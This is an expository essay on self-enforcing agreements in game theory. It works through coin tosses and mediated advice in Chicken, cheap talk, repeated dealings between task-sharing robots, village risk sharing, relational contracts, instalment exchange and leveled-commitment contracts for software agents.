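### A coin that both drivers can see

Without an enforcer, Ann and Bill could still toss a coin and agree that the winner will hold firm and the loser will yield. If Bill loses, he gets 2 by yielding and 0 by holding firm, so he yields. The loser of the parcel toss could keep the parcel and be no worse off than before the deal, but Bill would crash if he didn't yield. Each driver averages 4.5. In *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, the game theorist Roger Myerson described a similar toss as self-enforcing even though it has "no binding impact" on the players.

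Myerson's result on public signals, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein cited, limits what such a coin can achieve. Once both drivers have seen the coin, they face the original game with the same payoffs, and each knows what the agreement tells the other to do. If the two instructions do not form a Nash equilibrium, at least one driver gains by disobeying. Every result of the toss must therefore lead to an equilibrium, so the expected payoffs must be an average of equilibrium payoffs. Blume notes in *Correlation through Language Games* (2025) that the same limit applies to public conversation when everyone understands every message.

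Ann and Bill's payoffs add up to 9 in each equilibrium without randomising and to 28/3 in the mixed one. A public coin can therefore give them at most 14/3 each, or about 4.67, which they can also get by randomising separately. Tossing a coin to decide who yields gives them only 4.5 each on average, because it never lets both yield, which happens four times in nine in the mixed equilibrium. With other payoffs, the coin can do better than separate randomising. In Myerson's version of Chicken, drivers get 4 each if both yield, 5 and 1 if one does, and 0 if neither does. Tossing a coin then gives them 3 each on average, while randomising separately gives them 2.5.

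### Private advice

Ann and Bill can do better with a mediator, a trusted third party who draws an outcome at random and tells each driver only what that driver should do, though neither has to obey. Suppose the probability is 1/2 that the mediator tells both to yield, 1/4 that only Ann is told to yield, and 1/4 that only Bill is.

If Ann hears "hold firm", she knows that Bill has heard "yield". She gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying.

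If she hears "yield", the chance that Bill has also heard "yield" is 2/3, because both of them hear it twice as often as she alone does. She gets 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3 on average by obeying and 2/3 × 7 = 14/3 by holding firm, so she gains nothing by disobeying.

Bill is in the same position, so the contract needs no enforcement. Each driver is told to yield three-quarters of the time, and the average payoff is 3/4 × 14/3 + 1/4 × 7 = 5.25.

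No other private advice gives both drivers more. Let *a* be the probability that both hear "yield" and *b* the probability of each outcome in which only one does. A driver who hears "yield" obeys only if 6*a* + 2*b* ≥ 7*a*, so *a* can be at most 2*b*. The average payoff is

6*a* + 9*b* = 5.25(*a* + 2*b*) + 0.75(*a* − 2*b*).

The first bracket is at most 1, because it is a sum of probabilities, and the second is at most 0, so the average is at most 5.25. Treating the drivers differently would not raise this limit, because mixing an uneven plan half and half with its mirror image gives an even plan with the same average.

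When the expected payoff is 5.25, a driver who hears "yield" is indifferent between obeying and disobeying. If the mediator uses probabilities of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 instead, each driver strictly prefers to obey and still gets 5.22 on average.

Robert Aumann introduced plans of this kind in 1974, and game theorists call them correlated equilibria. *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes his original example, in which a device draws A, B or C with equal probability. It tells the first player only whether the letter is A and the second only whether it is C. In Ann and Bill's game, Ann would hold firm only on A and Bill only on C, so both would yield on B, and each would get 5 on average.

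Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defined a correlated equilibrium as a random choice of actions in which no player gains by departing from its own suggested action, provided the others follow theirs. Write *μ(a, b)* for the probability that the draw picks action *a* for Ann and *b* for Bill, and *u(a, b)* for Ann's payoff. For every action *a* that she might hear and every alternative *a′*, the plan must satisfy

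Σ *μ(a, b)* [*u(a, b)* − *u(a′, b)*] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over Bill's actions *b*. Bill's conditions have the same form. In the mediator's plan, Ann's condition for "yield" is 1/2 × (6 − 7) + 1/4 × (2 − 0) = 0, and for "hold firm" it is 1/4 × (7 − 6) = 1/4. A computer can find the best plan by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under conditions of this type.

The sum also explains why telling the players less can make more contracts self-enforcing. If Ann knew Bill's advice as well as her own, every term with a positive probability would have to be at least 0 by itself. The first term is −1/2, so she would hold firm whenever both had been told to yield. When she hears only her own advice, the possible gain of 1 from holding firm is offset by the risk of losing 2 in a crash. Any contract that satisfies the separate conditions also satisfies their sum, but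 the reverse is not true.

Forges and Ray report that the vast majority of subjects in experiments obeyed a mediator's recommendations, though it was hard to tell which of several possible reasons explained their behaviour.

Correlation may help larger groups even more. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) prove in *Extreme Equilibria* that if three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, a planner with almost any objective can find a better correlated equilibrium. For example, if three players with two actions each all randomise, all eight combinations of actions can occur, but a correlated equilibrium that is the single best one for some objective uses at most seven. The better equilibrium may be another Nash equilibrium with less randomising, and it need not be better for every player.

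### Signing before the draw

With private advice, each player can still disobey after hearing it. Forges and Ray also discuss an intermediate arrangement, due to Moulin and Vial, in which players decide before the draw whether to commit, and those who commit must follow the advice.

In Moulin and Vial's example, each player has three actions, and the only correlated equilibrium gives 3 to each. A lottery over three equally likely outcomes, with payoffs (3, 3), (7, 2) and (2, 7), gives each player an average of 4. If one player commits to the lottery and the other refuses, the one who refuses can get at most 8/3, so both are willing to commit. But whoever draws the 2 could get 4 by switching to another action, so the commitment must be binding.

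### No signal helps in the prisoner's dilemma

In the parcel swap, Ann gained 1 by keeping her parcel, whatever Bill did. A signal can change only her estimate of what he will do, so neither a public coin nor secret advice can give her a reason to post it.

Aumann used a version in which players lose more without enforcement. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 6. Under a binding contract, they would toss a coin to decide who cooperates alone, for an average of 3 each. Without enforcement, the loser of the toss would defect to get 1 instead of 0, so both players end up with 1.

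### Replacing the mediator

If Ann and Bill have no coin, they can simulate a coin flip by talking. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, a survey of non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs, suggest that each player name "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If the answers match, one player gets its preferred outcome, and if they differ, the other does. Neither player can bias the result as long as the other chooses at random.

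Private advice is harder to replace, because each person in a two-person conversation hears everything the other says. Blume reviews several ways around this. Groups of four or more can use private conversations among some of their members. Two players can exchange urns, or rely on limits to each other's computing power. Lehrer and Sorin (1997) showed that even a mediator who speaks only in public can replace private advice, if the players first send the mediator private messages. Each player then combines the public announcement with its own message, which the others have not seen.

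Blume's own method uses imperfect understanding. A physician and a lawyer each send one of two technical terms, chosen at random. Each has a 2/3 chance of understanding the other's vocabulary. A player who understands both terms can work out who should hold firm, and a player who doesn't understand yields. With Ann and Bill's payoffs, each would get 5, the same as in Aumann's plan with three letters. If both always understood, the messages would work like a public coin flip, and each would get 4.5.

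### Promises that carry no information

A contract may enforce itself in the sense that nobody gains by breaking it while the others keep it, and still leave the parties with little reason to expect the others to keep it. Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In Farrell and Rabin's telling of his example, Artemis and Calliope each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits:

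| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, but each should hunt stag only if she is at least 7/8 sure that the other will. Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. If she means it, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she will then get 9 instead of 0. If she secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she will then get 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise in both cases, so Calliope learns nothing from it.

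Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Artemis's promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is neither. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would do "a good deal" to help the hunters coordinate.

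Farrell had argued in 1988 that the order of events matters. If Artemis chooses her move first and then speaks, Aumann's criticism is compelling. If she speaks first and expects Calliope to believe her, she does best to hunt stag.

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested these ideas in Barcelona with 252 people, mostly students, who played for small sums with changing, anonymous partners. In the games with messages, one player in each pair sent a note saying which move he or she intended to make or had made.

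| Game and order of events | Both made the cooperative move |
|---|---|
| **Stag hunt, message before move** | 86% |
| **Stag hunt, sender's move before message** | 38% |
| **Stag hunt, no message** | 16% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, message before move** | 2% |

The messages clearly carried information when the sender wrote them before moving. The result is less certain when the sender moved first, because it comes from only six groups, which behaved very differently from one another. When a message named the cooperative move, the senders and receivers in one group always made that move, but those in another made it only 3 times out of 46. In the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating was against the sender's interest, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about a tenth of them did.

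Aumann's objection applies to Chicken too. Ann gets more if Bill yields, whether or not she yields herself, so she wants him to believe she will hold firm whatever she plans to do. Ann and Bill also can't count on conversation to produce a fair toss. In a similar game, Farrell and Rabin expected each player to argue for its own preferred equilibrium. A designer can avoid that argument by making the toss part of the negotiation rules.

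### When a group could leave together

The equilibrium conditions consider only one player leaving the agreement at a time. In 1959, Aumann proposed a stricter test, under which an agreement fails if any group could leave together and make all its members better off. This test rejects too many agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, it rejects mutual defection because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together, even though each would then want to defect.

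Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston suggested in 1987 that a group's departure from an agreement should count against it only if no smaller group within that group would gain by breaking away. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, applied this idea to agreements with correlated actions. For two players, an agreement is coalition-proof only if no other correlated equilibrium gives both of them more. In Chicken, the mixed equilibrium is not coalition-proof because Ann and Bill would both gain by switching to the mediator's plan. The mediator's plan is coalition-proof. Both players would prefer the 6 they would get by always yielding, but this doesn't rule out the plan because neither would keep an agreement to always yield.

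Moreno and Wooders also describe a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two. Suppose players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails. No player gains by switching alone, but players 1 and 2 can both switch to tails and win. If all three randomise separately, players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average, but they could break even by both choosing heads.

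The only agreement that passes the test is for players 1 and 2 to follow a fair coin that player 3 cannot see, while player 3 randomises separately. Each player then gets 0 on average. Players 1 and 2 need to see the coin to match each other, but if player 3 saw it too, player 3 would win every time. Some other games have no agreement that passes the test.

### What a negotiation protocol can offer

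A negotiation protocol can safely offer a public coin flip without an enforcer if every outcome the coin could select is already an equilibrium. A coin toss for the right of way meets this condition, but a multi-plan deal does not if the loser has to work for a goal that is worth nothing to it.

Each agent also has to move without seeing the other's move. If Bill loses the toss but drives into the middle of the road, and Ann sees this before she chooses, she does best to yield, and he gets 7. The protocol could have both agents submit sealed moves, but it would then have to make sure that they carry them out.

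A trusted mediator can offer more deals without the power to punish. In Ann and Bill's game, private advice raises the best equal payoff from 14/3 to 5.25, which closes 7/16 of the gap to the binding contract's 6. But the mediator needs to know the payoffs. If Ann got 1 instead of 2 when only she yields, she would disobey the advice to yield, because obeying would give her 13/3 on average and holding firm would give her 14/3.

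The mediator also has to keep each player's advice secret from the other. If Ann secretly learned what Bill had been told, she could hold firm whenever he was going to yield. Her average payoff would rise from 5.25 to 5.75, and his would fall to 3.25. Each player therefore has a reason to bribe the mediator or break into its records. If each learned the other's advice and thought the other had not, they would crash half the time and average only 2.25 each.

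In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator cannot help by giving advice, even if it keeps each player's advice completely secret from the other. It would need some further power, such as moving on the players' behalf or penalizing them for a breach.

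## Repeated dealings and payment by instalments

The prospect of more deals may give the loser of a multi-plan deal a reason to help the winner, which a mediator's advice does not. Suppose the two robots meet every morning with new conflicting goals and toss a coin each time. As before, the winner gets 8 and the loser −2, so each robot averages 3 per deal.

A loser that refuses to help saves 2 units of work. If the refusal ends the arrangement, each robot then gets a lower average payoff, *v*, in every later round, so the refusal costs 3 − *v* per round. How much that matters today depends on the discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives how much a payoff in the next round counts now. A payoff two rounds away counts *d*² as much, and so on, and these weights add up to *d*/(1 − *d*). The loser therefore helps if

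2 ≤ (3 − *v*) *d*/(1 − *d*), which is the same as *d* ≥ 2/(5 − *v*).

If the loser can pursue its own goal instead of doing nothing, it gains 4 by breaking the deal, and the condition becomes *d* ≥ 4/(7 − *v*).

| What happens after a breakdown | *v* | Lowest *d* if the loser can only stop work | Lowest *d* if it can pursue its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The robots block each other** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
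| **They toss a coin and the winner works alone** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| **Each works alone at its own table** | 2 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

The better the robots can do without the deal, the harder it is to sustain. Semi-cooperative deals need more patience, because the loser gains 10 by moving the last block. If the robots would otherwise toss a coin and let the winner do everything alone, *d* must be at least 0.83.

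The discount factor can also stand for the chance of meeting again. If the robots don't mind waiting but each round has an even chance of being the last, *d* is 0.5 and they will play one more round on average. With *v* = 1, the loser gives up 2 today to keep an expected 2 later, which is just enough.

These thresholds assume that the same two robots meet each time, for the same stakes, with no known last round. They also assume that the winner always notices a refusal and a single refusal ends the arrangement for good. If the winner noticed only half of all refusals, the threshold of 0.4 would rise to 0.57. Past tosses make no difference, because a robot that has lost five in a row is no more or less likely to win the next one.

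Even patient robots may fail to cooperate. If each expects the other to refuse from now on, neither has a reason to help.

### Sharing the luck of the harvest

Villagers who insure each other without a court face a similar problem, with weather, pests and illness in place of the coin. Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Gift-Giving, Quasi-Credit and Reciprocity*, describe the fishermen of Purakkad in southern India, whose catches vary widely from day to day. Those who have a bad day borrow without interest from luckier crews. On average, each fisherman lends, borrows or repays every other day.

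Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, modelled two households that divide a harvest they can't store. Let *y* be what a household harvests this year and *c* what it consumes under the arrangement. Let *V* be the value, from next year on, of staying in the arrangement, and *A* the value of managing alone. The household stays if

*u*(*c*) + *dV* ≥ *u*(*y*) + *dA*,

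where *u* measures how much it benefits from a year's consumption. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, so the household prefers a steady income to a risky one with the same average. Economists call this inequality the participation constraint. It has to hold for both households after every possible harvest, so it is a version of individual rationality after the flip that also counts future dealings.

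In one of Kocherlakota's examples, each year one of two households, with equal chances, harvests 1 and the other harvests nothing. The benefit from consuming *c* is √*c*, and the discount factor *d* is 0.5. If they always split the harvest equally, each gets √0.5, or about 0.707, every year, for a discounted total of 1.414. If the lucky household instead keeps everything, it gets 1 this year. It then averages 0.5 a year without sharing, which adds 0.5 to the discounted total. Since 1.5 is more than 1.414, it keeps the harvest.

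A smaller gift is still possible. The lucky household is willing to give up to 0.36, because it then gets √0.64 = 0.8 this year and expects 0.7 a year afterwards, for the same total of 1.5. The average of 0.7 is close to the 0.707 from equal shares and well above the 0.5 from managing alone, so the households lose very little in this case by being unable to bind themselves. Equal shares would hold only if *d* were at least 0.586.

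Kocherlakota proved that the constraint binds, meaning that it holds with nothing to spare, only on a household that has been lucky. In the village, that household wants to leave because it has to hand something over, whereas in the robots' deal the loser of the toss wants to leave because it has to do the work.

Full sharing is always possible even if only one household can bind itself, as long as the household that remains free gets a large enough part of the harvest. In the example, the free household would need 0.5625 every year, leaving the bound household 0.4375, which it would still prefer to managing alone.

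How fully two households can insure each other also depends on how closely their harvests move together. Bell, Gersbach and Haller (2024), in *Mutual Insurance in the Village and Beyond*, found that patient households can insure each other fully if one tends to do well when the other does badly. Partial insurance is possible more generally.

### Past help as debt

The simplest arrangement makes each gift depend only on this year's incomes. *Reciprocity without Commitment* (Coate and Ravallion, 1993) works out the best arrangement of this type for two households and shows how it falls short of full sharing. But households can often do better by taking past gifts into account. A household that gives today gets a claim to help if it is ever in need, but this claim may be worth little if the household seems unlikely to need help. Adding a repayment makes giving more attractive.

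The rule for setting these repayments came from research on wages. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a firm that insures a worker against changes in the market wage, when either can leave at any time and trade at the market wage instead. In the best self-enforcing contract, each market wage has a range of contract wages around it. When the market wage changes, the contract wage stays the same if it is within the new range, and otherwise moves to the nearest edge of that range.

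Thomas and Worrall (2007) explain why the wage moves so little in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*. Suppose the firm plans to cut the wage next year, even though it would not be tempted to leave if the wage stayed the same. It could instead pay slightly less now and slightly more next year than planned. Because the worker values steady pay, the firm could keep the worker equally well off at a lower cost. The wage should therefore fall only when the firm would otherwise leave, and rise only when the worker would.

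*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) extends the rule to two households that both face risk. In one of the paper's examples, each household keeps the same share of total consumption as last year unless one of them would then leave, in which case the shares change by the smallest amount that the best arrangement allows.

Suppose each household in this example normally earns 1,000 and has a one in ten chance each year, independent of the other's, of losing half of it. They cannot share at all if *d* is below 0.855, and they eventually reach full sharing if it is above 0.965. These thresholds are much higher than the robots' because exactly one household is in trouble in only 18% of years, so a household loses little if the arrangement ends.

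In the intermediate case of *d* = 0.95, the conditions imply that when Ann's household has a bad year and Bill's doesn't, Bill gives her about 235, less than the 250 needed for equal shares. This leaves him with 765 and Ann with 735. He now has 51% of their joint income, and he keeps that share in later years. Ann therefore pays him 20 in every normal year, when both earn 1,000, and 10 if both lose half their income.

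These payments look like instalments on a loan, but they end the next time only one household has a bad year. If that household is Ann's, she gets another 235 and starts paying 20 again, with nothing added for the earlier loan. If it is Bill's, she gives him 235 and he becomes the debtor, and she owes nothing more for her earlier loan.

Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment*, showed that households that are patient enough eventually share risk fully, so luck no longer affects their consumption. Less patient households never do, and although their starting positions eventually stop mattering, their consumption still rises and falls with good and bad harvests.

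Real village loans have much of this flexibility. Thomas and Worrall's paper on gifts reports a nine-month survey of 206 households in four Philippine villages. More than 80% of the loans were interest-free, fewer than 3% had a repayment schedule, and only 1% required collateral. Nearly a fifth of the loans settled during the survey were not repaid in full, but only one lender complained of a default. The other lenders had agreed to forgive part of the debt because the borrower was in difficulty.

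Thomas and Worrall contrast these loans with a scheme among small-scale fishermen in Senegal, who promised to rescue each other at sea and help replace lost equipment. These groups often broke down because members who contributed and never needed help grew frustrated. Repayments from those who had been rescued might have kept these members in the scheme.

### What the Indian villages showed

Ligon and colleagues tested their theory on six years of survey data from three villages in southern India. With full sharing, a household's share of village consumption would not change when its share of village income did. With no sharing, the two would change together. The table shows how much of a change in income share carried over into consumption share.

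| | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Households in the sample** | 34 | 36 | 36 |
| **Observed response** | 28% | 12% | 13% |
| **Response predicted by the theory** | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13% |
| **Estimated discount factor** | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The households shared most, but not all, of their risk. The predictions are very close to the observed responses in Shirapur and Kanzara. In Aurepalle, the predicted response is less than half of the observed one, though Ligon and colleagues described the overall match as good.

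They also checked whether income could explain the part of consumption that the theory had not predicted. Across the three villages, the coefficient on income was effectively zero (0.001), compared with 0.236 for the version without debt. The estimated penalties for breach, such as social disapproval, were also close to zero, so the prospect of losing future help could account for most of the sharing.

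The same estimates predicted much more inequality between households than there was, because the wealthier households consumed less than expected. When Ligon and colleagues chose estimates to fit the level of consumption instead, the predicted response to income fell to about 0.03%. They could not find one set of estimates that explained both the yearly changes and the differences between households.

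Savings may be part of the explanation. The calculations left them out, although recorded income in Aurepalle was between 1.6 and 2.9 times consumption. Savings make it easier for a household to manage alone, which makes the arrangement harder to sustain, as a higher *v* does for the robots. But a household could also hand some of its savings to others as a bond, which it would lose if it left. Allowing savings could therefore make the arrangement easier or harder to sustain. Public insurance may also weaken private arrangements by making life outside them safer.

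Another problem is that Ligon and colleagues treated each household as sharing risk with the rest of its village. In a group that large, consumption should respond more to a rise in income than to a fall, because threats to leave come mainly from lucky households. *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (2015) points out that with only two households, the responses have to be symmetric, because any gain in one's share is the other's loss. *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* finds that the theory fits the data much better when households can form their own insurance groups, which are far smaller than a village. A large group is vulnerable because some of its members can leave together and keep insuring each other.

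### Promises between firms and workers

Firms also rely on promises that no court could enforce. For example, an employer may promise a bonus for good work that both sides can recognise but neither could prove to a judge. Economists call such agreements relational contracts. Lester Telser gave an early general account of self-enforcing agreements in 1980.

A party can credibly promise to pay only as much as it would lose if the relationship ended. Halac (2012) describes this limit as the value of the relationship. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year more with a particular worker than it could without, and its discount factor is 0.9. If it withheld a promised bonus at the end of the year, it would lose 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90 in later profits, so it can credibly promise a bonus of up to 90. This is the same calculation as for the robots, with the bonus in place of the 2 units of work.

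Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 that the difference between the best and worst rewards the parties promise cannot exceed what they would jointly lose by separating. This limit depends on the joint value of the relationship because the parties can use payments to divide that value between them as needed.

MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) proved that self-enforcing employment contracts need a strictly positive surplus, meaning that the worker and firm together must do better than they could apart. If they would lose nothing by separating, they can't make credible promises to each other. If there is a surplus, both piece rates and informal bonuses can work. Severance pay and bonds do not make any further outcomes possible.

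### One exchange in many small deliveries

Parties who expect to deal only once can try to create repeated dealings by dividing the exchange into parts. Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, studied this for software agents, which may be hard to trace after taking the goods or the money. They looked for ways to divide an exchange so that neither side would ever gain by disappearing partway through.

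Suppose a seller has ten boxes of goods. Each box costs the seller 1 to supply and is worth 3 to the buyer, and they agree on a price of 2 per box. If the seller delivers all ten at once, the buyer can save 20 by not paying. If the seller waits for payment for each box before delivering the next, the buyer can take at most one box without paying.

But the buyer has no reason to pay for the tenth box, because no more boxes are coming. The seller can foresee this and won't deliver the tenth box. The ninth is then effectively the last, so the buyer won't pay for that one either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first box. Smaller deliveries don't help, since there is still a last one.

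A small cost of breach solves the problem. Suppose the buyer loses 0.5 by failing to pay, perhaps because it has to open a new account. It will then pay for a last delivery of a quarter of a box, which costs 0.5. Forty deliveries of that size would complete the exchange.

The earlier deliveries can be larger, because a buyer that doesn't pay would also lose its profit on everything still to come. When the buyer owes money for the second-last delivery, it still expects to make 0.25 on the final quarter of a box. It would therefore lose 0.75 by not paying, so this delivery can contain 0.375 of a box. Working backwards, each delivery can be one and a half times as large as the one after it, and eight deliveries are enough for the whole exchange. Even if breach cost only 0.01, eighteen would be enough. The seller should start with large deliveries and finish with small ones. This works only if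 the seller can divide the goods finely and each extra delivery doesn't cost too much to make.

No such schedule exists if neither party loses anything by breaching and they have no later dealings to protect. In any exchange with a fixed number of steps, whoever must give something up last does better by refusing. Expecting this, whoever must give something up in the step before also does better by refusing, and the same reasoning applies back to the first step. Cryptographers face a related problem when two people exchange signatures by sending messages in turn. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that no fixed procedure can guarantee fairness without a trusted third party, because at some point one person must have a valid signed contract while the other doesn't.

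In 2002, Tuomas Sandholm and XiaoFeng Wang studied which exchanges a third party can make safe, including a third party that steps in only when something goes wrong. The parties can also change what they exchange. For example, a buyer can tear a banknote in two and give the seller one half before delivery and the other half afterwards. The buyer gains nothing by keeping the second half, which is worthless on its own, but also has no positive reason to hand it over and might demand a discount for doing so.

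Payment by instalments works only if each side gives the other something of value. It cannot make a single multi-plan deal work, because the loser gets nothing in return at any stage of its work.

### Known endings, strangers and second chances

The robots' arrangement also unravels if they know which round will be the last. If it is the tenth, the loser of that round will refuse to help, regardless of earlier rounds. The loser of the ninth round then has nothing to lose by refusing, and so on back to the first. A penalty of 2 for refusing would be enough to secure help in the last round, and therefore in all the others. Ligon and colleagues note that direct penalties protect village insurance from unravelling in the same way. Without a penalty, the robots need to be uncertain about which round will be the last. If they don't mind waiting and a breakdown would leave them with nothing, a 40%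 chance of another round each time is enough.

Changing partners can also remove the threat. If a robot that refuses to help can find a new partner the next morning who doesn't know about the refusal, then *v* is 3 and the robot loses nothing by refusing. A shared record of refusals would help, but only if robots could not easily change their names. Established robots could instead require every newcomer to help without a coin toss in its first round. The newcomer would then get −2 instead of an average of 3, a loss of 5. A robot thinking of refusing and then leaving would compare the 2 it saves today with 5*d*, so it would help and stay if *d* were at least 0.4. Honest newcomers would have to take this loss too.

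The threat to end the arrangement may also be hard to believe. After a refusal, both robots would gain by forgiving it and starting again. If they can both foresee this, refusing carries no penalty, so the loser has no reason to help.

A better punishment would hurt only the robot that refused. Suppose that robot has to help in the next round without a toss, after which the robots go back to tossing a coin. It again loses 5 in that round, so it helps in the first place if *d* is at least 0.4, provided it could get nothing elsewhere. If it refuses to accept the punishment, it saves another 2 but faces the same punishment a round later, so the threshold is the same. The other robot gets 8 during the punishment instead of an average of 3, so it would not agree to cancel it.

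Ligon and colleagues describe a similar solution for households. After a breach, the households continue to share risk, but on the terms that are worst for the one that broke the agreement and best for the other. The injured household then has nothing to gain from renegotiating, and neither has to give up the insurance.

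## Contracts that can be broken for a price

Agents that will never meet again can't threaten each other with worse terms next time, but when they sign a contract, they can agree on a penalty for leaving it. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) describes a leveled-commitment contract for software agents, which either party may leave by paying the other the agreed penalty. If the penalty is zero, the party is free to leave, and if it is more than the party could ever gain by leaving, the contract is binding.

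Sandholm and Lesser wanted agents to leave a contract when something better turned up, whereas penalty clauses normally exist to make people perform. A haulier's agent might accept a load on Monday, then find a better one on Tuesday, or the lorry might break down. In the contract net protocol, a 1980 system for sharing out jobs among programs, the agent that had handed out a job could cancel it halfway through and pay nothing. That worked because the programs had a common goal and did not need compensation for wasted work.

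Self-interested agents could instead write a contingency contract, which lists what each party must do in each possible event. A coin-flip deal is a very simple example, with one event that both sides can see. For a haulier the list would be very long, since any new order or breakdown might matter, alone or in combination. Only one party can see some of these events, and it may lie about them. A leveled-commitment contract needs no list, because each agent decides for itself whether what it has learned makes it worth paying the penalty to leave the contract.

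### Signing, waiting and leaving

Suppose a buyer needs one job done and a seller has time for one job. They sign a contract that sets a price for the job and a penalty for each party. Each then privately learns its best outside offer and declares whether it is leaving the contract. A party that leaves pays its penalty to the other, and both are free to take their outside offers. If neither leaves, the seller does the job and the buyer pays the price.

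In Sandholm and Lesser's example, the buyer's outside offer is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, and the seller's any price from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the buyer pays 50 on average and the seller earns 55. No binding contract can suit both, because the buyer would not agree to pay more than 50 and the seller would not accept less than 55.

In another example, the price is 52.5, and the penalty for leaving is 26.25 for the buyer and 30 for the seller. In equilibrium, the buyer leaves if its outside offer is below 20.50, and the seller leaves if its outside offer is above 90.24. The two carry out the contract about 65% of the time.

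| | Buyer pays on average | Seller earns on average | Combined gain over no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| **Binding contract at 52.5** | 52.5 | 52.5 | −5 |
| **Penalties of 26.25 and 30** | 44.94 | 59.81 | 9.9 |
| **No penalties** | 44.62 | 60.95 | 11.3 |
| **Penalties of 11.6 and 9.4** | 44.43 | 62.90 | 13.5 |

The contract protects each party if its outside offer turns out to be bad, but still lets it accept a very good one. Both parties do better than they would alone, even though no binding contract was possible.

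The last two rows of the table follow from the same equations and show that the penalties in the example are too high. Even a free right to cancel would be better for both parties. The best penalties at this price are about 11.6 for the buyer and 9.4 for the seller. The parties would gain 15.2 if they could see each other's offers and always did what was best for them jointly, and well-chosen penalties achieve most of that gain.

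### Waiting for the other side to leave

Suppose the buyer has an outside offer of 24. If it leaves the contract, it pays 24 for the job and a penalty of 26.25, a total of 50.25, which is less than the contract price of 52.5. But there is an 18% chance that the seller will leave. If the buyer has stayed, it would then be free to take the outside offer without paying a penalty, and would collect a penalty of 30 from the seller. The buyer therefore expects to pay 42.0 if it stays and 44.9 if it leaves, so it stays.

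In general, let *P* be the contract price, *x* the buyer's outside offer and *q* the chance that the seller leaves. The buyer should leave only if

(1 − *q*)(*P* − *x*) > its penalty.

A buyer that leaves pays the penalty for certain, but leaving saves it *P* − *x* only if the seller would otherwise have held it to the contract. The seller reasons the same way. Sandholm and Lesser call this strategic breach, although it makes agents leave less often than they should.

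For example, if the buyer's outside offer is 24 and the seller's is 85, both stay, and the buyer pays the seller 52.5. If both had left and paid their penalties, the buyer would have paid 20.25 overall and the seller would have earned 81.25. Such waiting lowers the average combined gain to 9.9, from the 12.1 that agents would get if they ignored each other's plans.

The rules for declaring a departure affect how reluctant agents are to leave. If neither party pays when both leave, the thresholds in the example move to 19.03 and 88.67. If the seller has to declare first, the buyer's decision becomes simple. If the seller has left, the buyer doesn't declare a departure and collects the penalty. Otherwise, it compares its outside offer plus the penalty with the price. For the same contract and the same chance that the buyer leaves, the seller is more reluctant to leave under this rule than under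 either of the others.

Without a trusted third party, each agent would like to declare its decision last. Sandholm and Lesser solve this by having the agents exchange encrypted decisions and send the keys only after both decisions have arrived.

*Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) found that these rules all give the same combined payoff once the parties have chosen the best price and penalties for each rule. This holds only for risk-neutral agents, which care about their average payoff and not about how much it varies.

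### When an exit helps both sides

Leveled commitment can also improve on a binding contract that both parties would have signed. Suppose the seller's outside offers run from 0 to 80 and average 40, and the two agree on a binding price of 45. They could instead raise the price to 46, let the buyer leave for a penalty of 6, and make the seller's penalty too high to be worth paying. If the buyer leaves, the seller gets the 6 and an average of 40 elsewhere, so it averages 46 either way. The buyer leaves whenever its outside offer is below 40, and its average cost falls from 45 to 38.

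Sandholm and Lesser proved that some contract of this type beats any binding one for both parties if there is a chance that the buyer's outside offer will be below the seller's average one, or that the seller's will be above the buyer's average one. (They also assume a limit on how good the other party's outside offer can be, so that a high enough penalty will hold it.)

The result can fail when one side's departure leaves the other with no alternative. If the seller had to turn down its only other job to sign, the buyer's departure would leave the seller with nothing and cost it more than the buyer saved. No penalty can then make both better off than a binding contract would, because the departure creates no net gain to share.

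### Choosing the penalties

In *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts*, Sandholm and colleagues (1999) showed how to compute when each party will leave a given contract, and how to find the best price and penalties. They extended the method to contracts with more than two parties. An online service did the calculations, and it was called eCommitter by the time Sandholm and Lesser (2002) published *Leveled-Commitment Contracting*.

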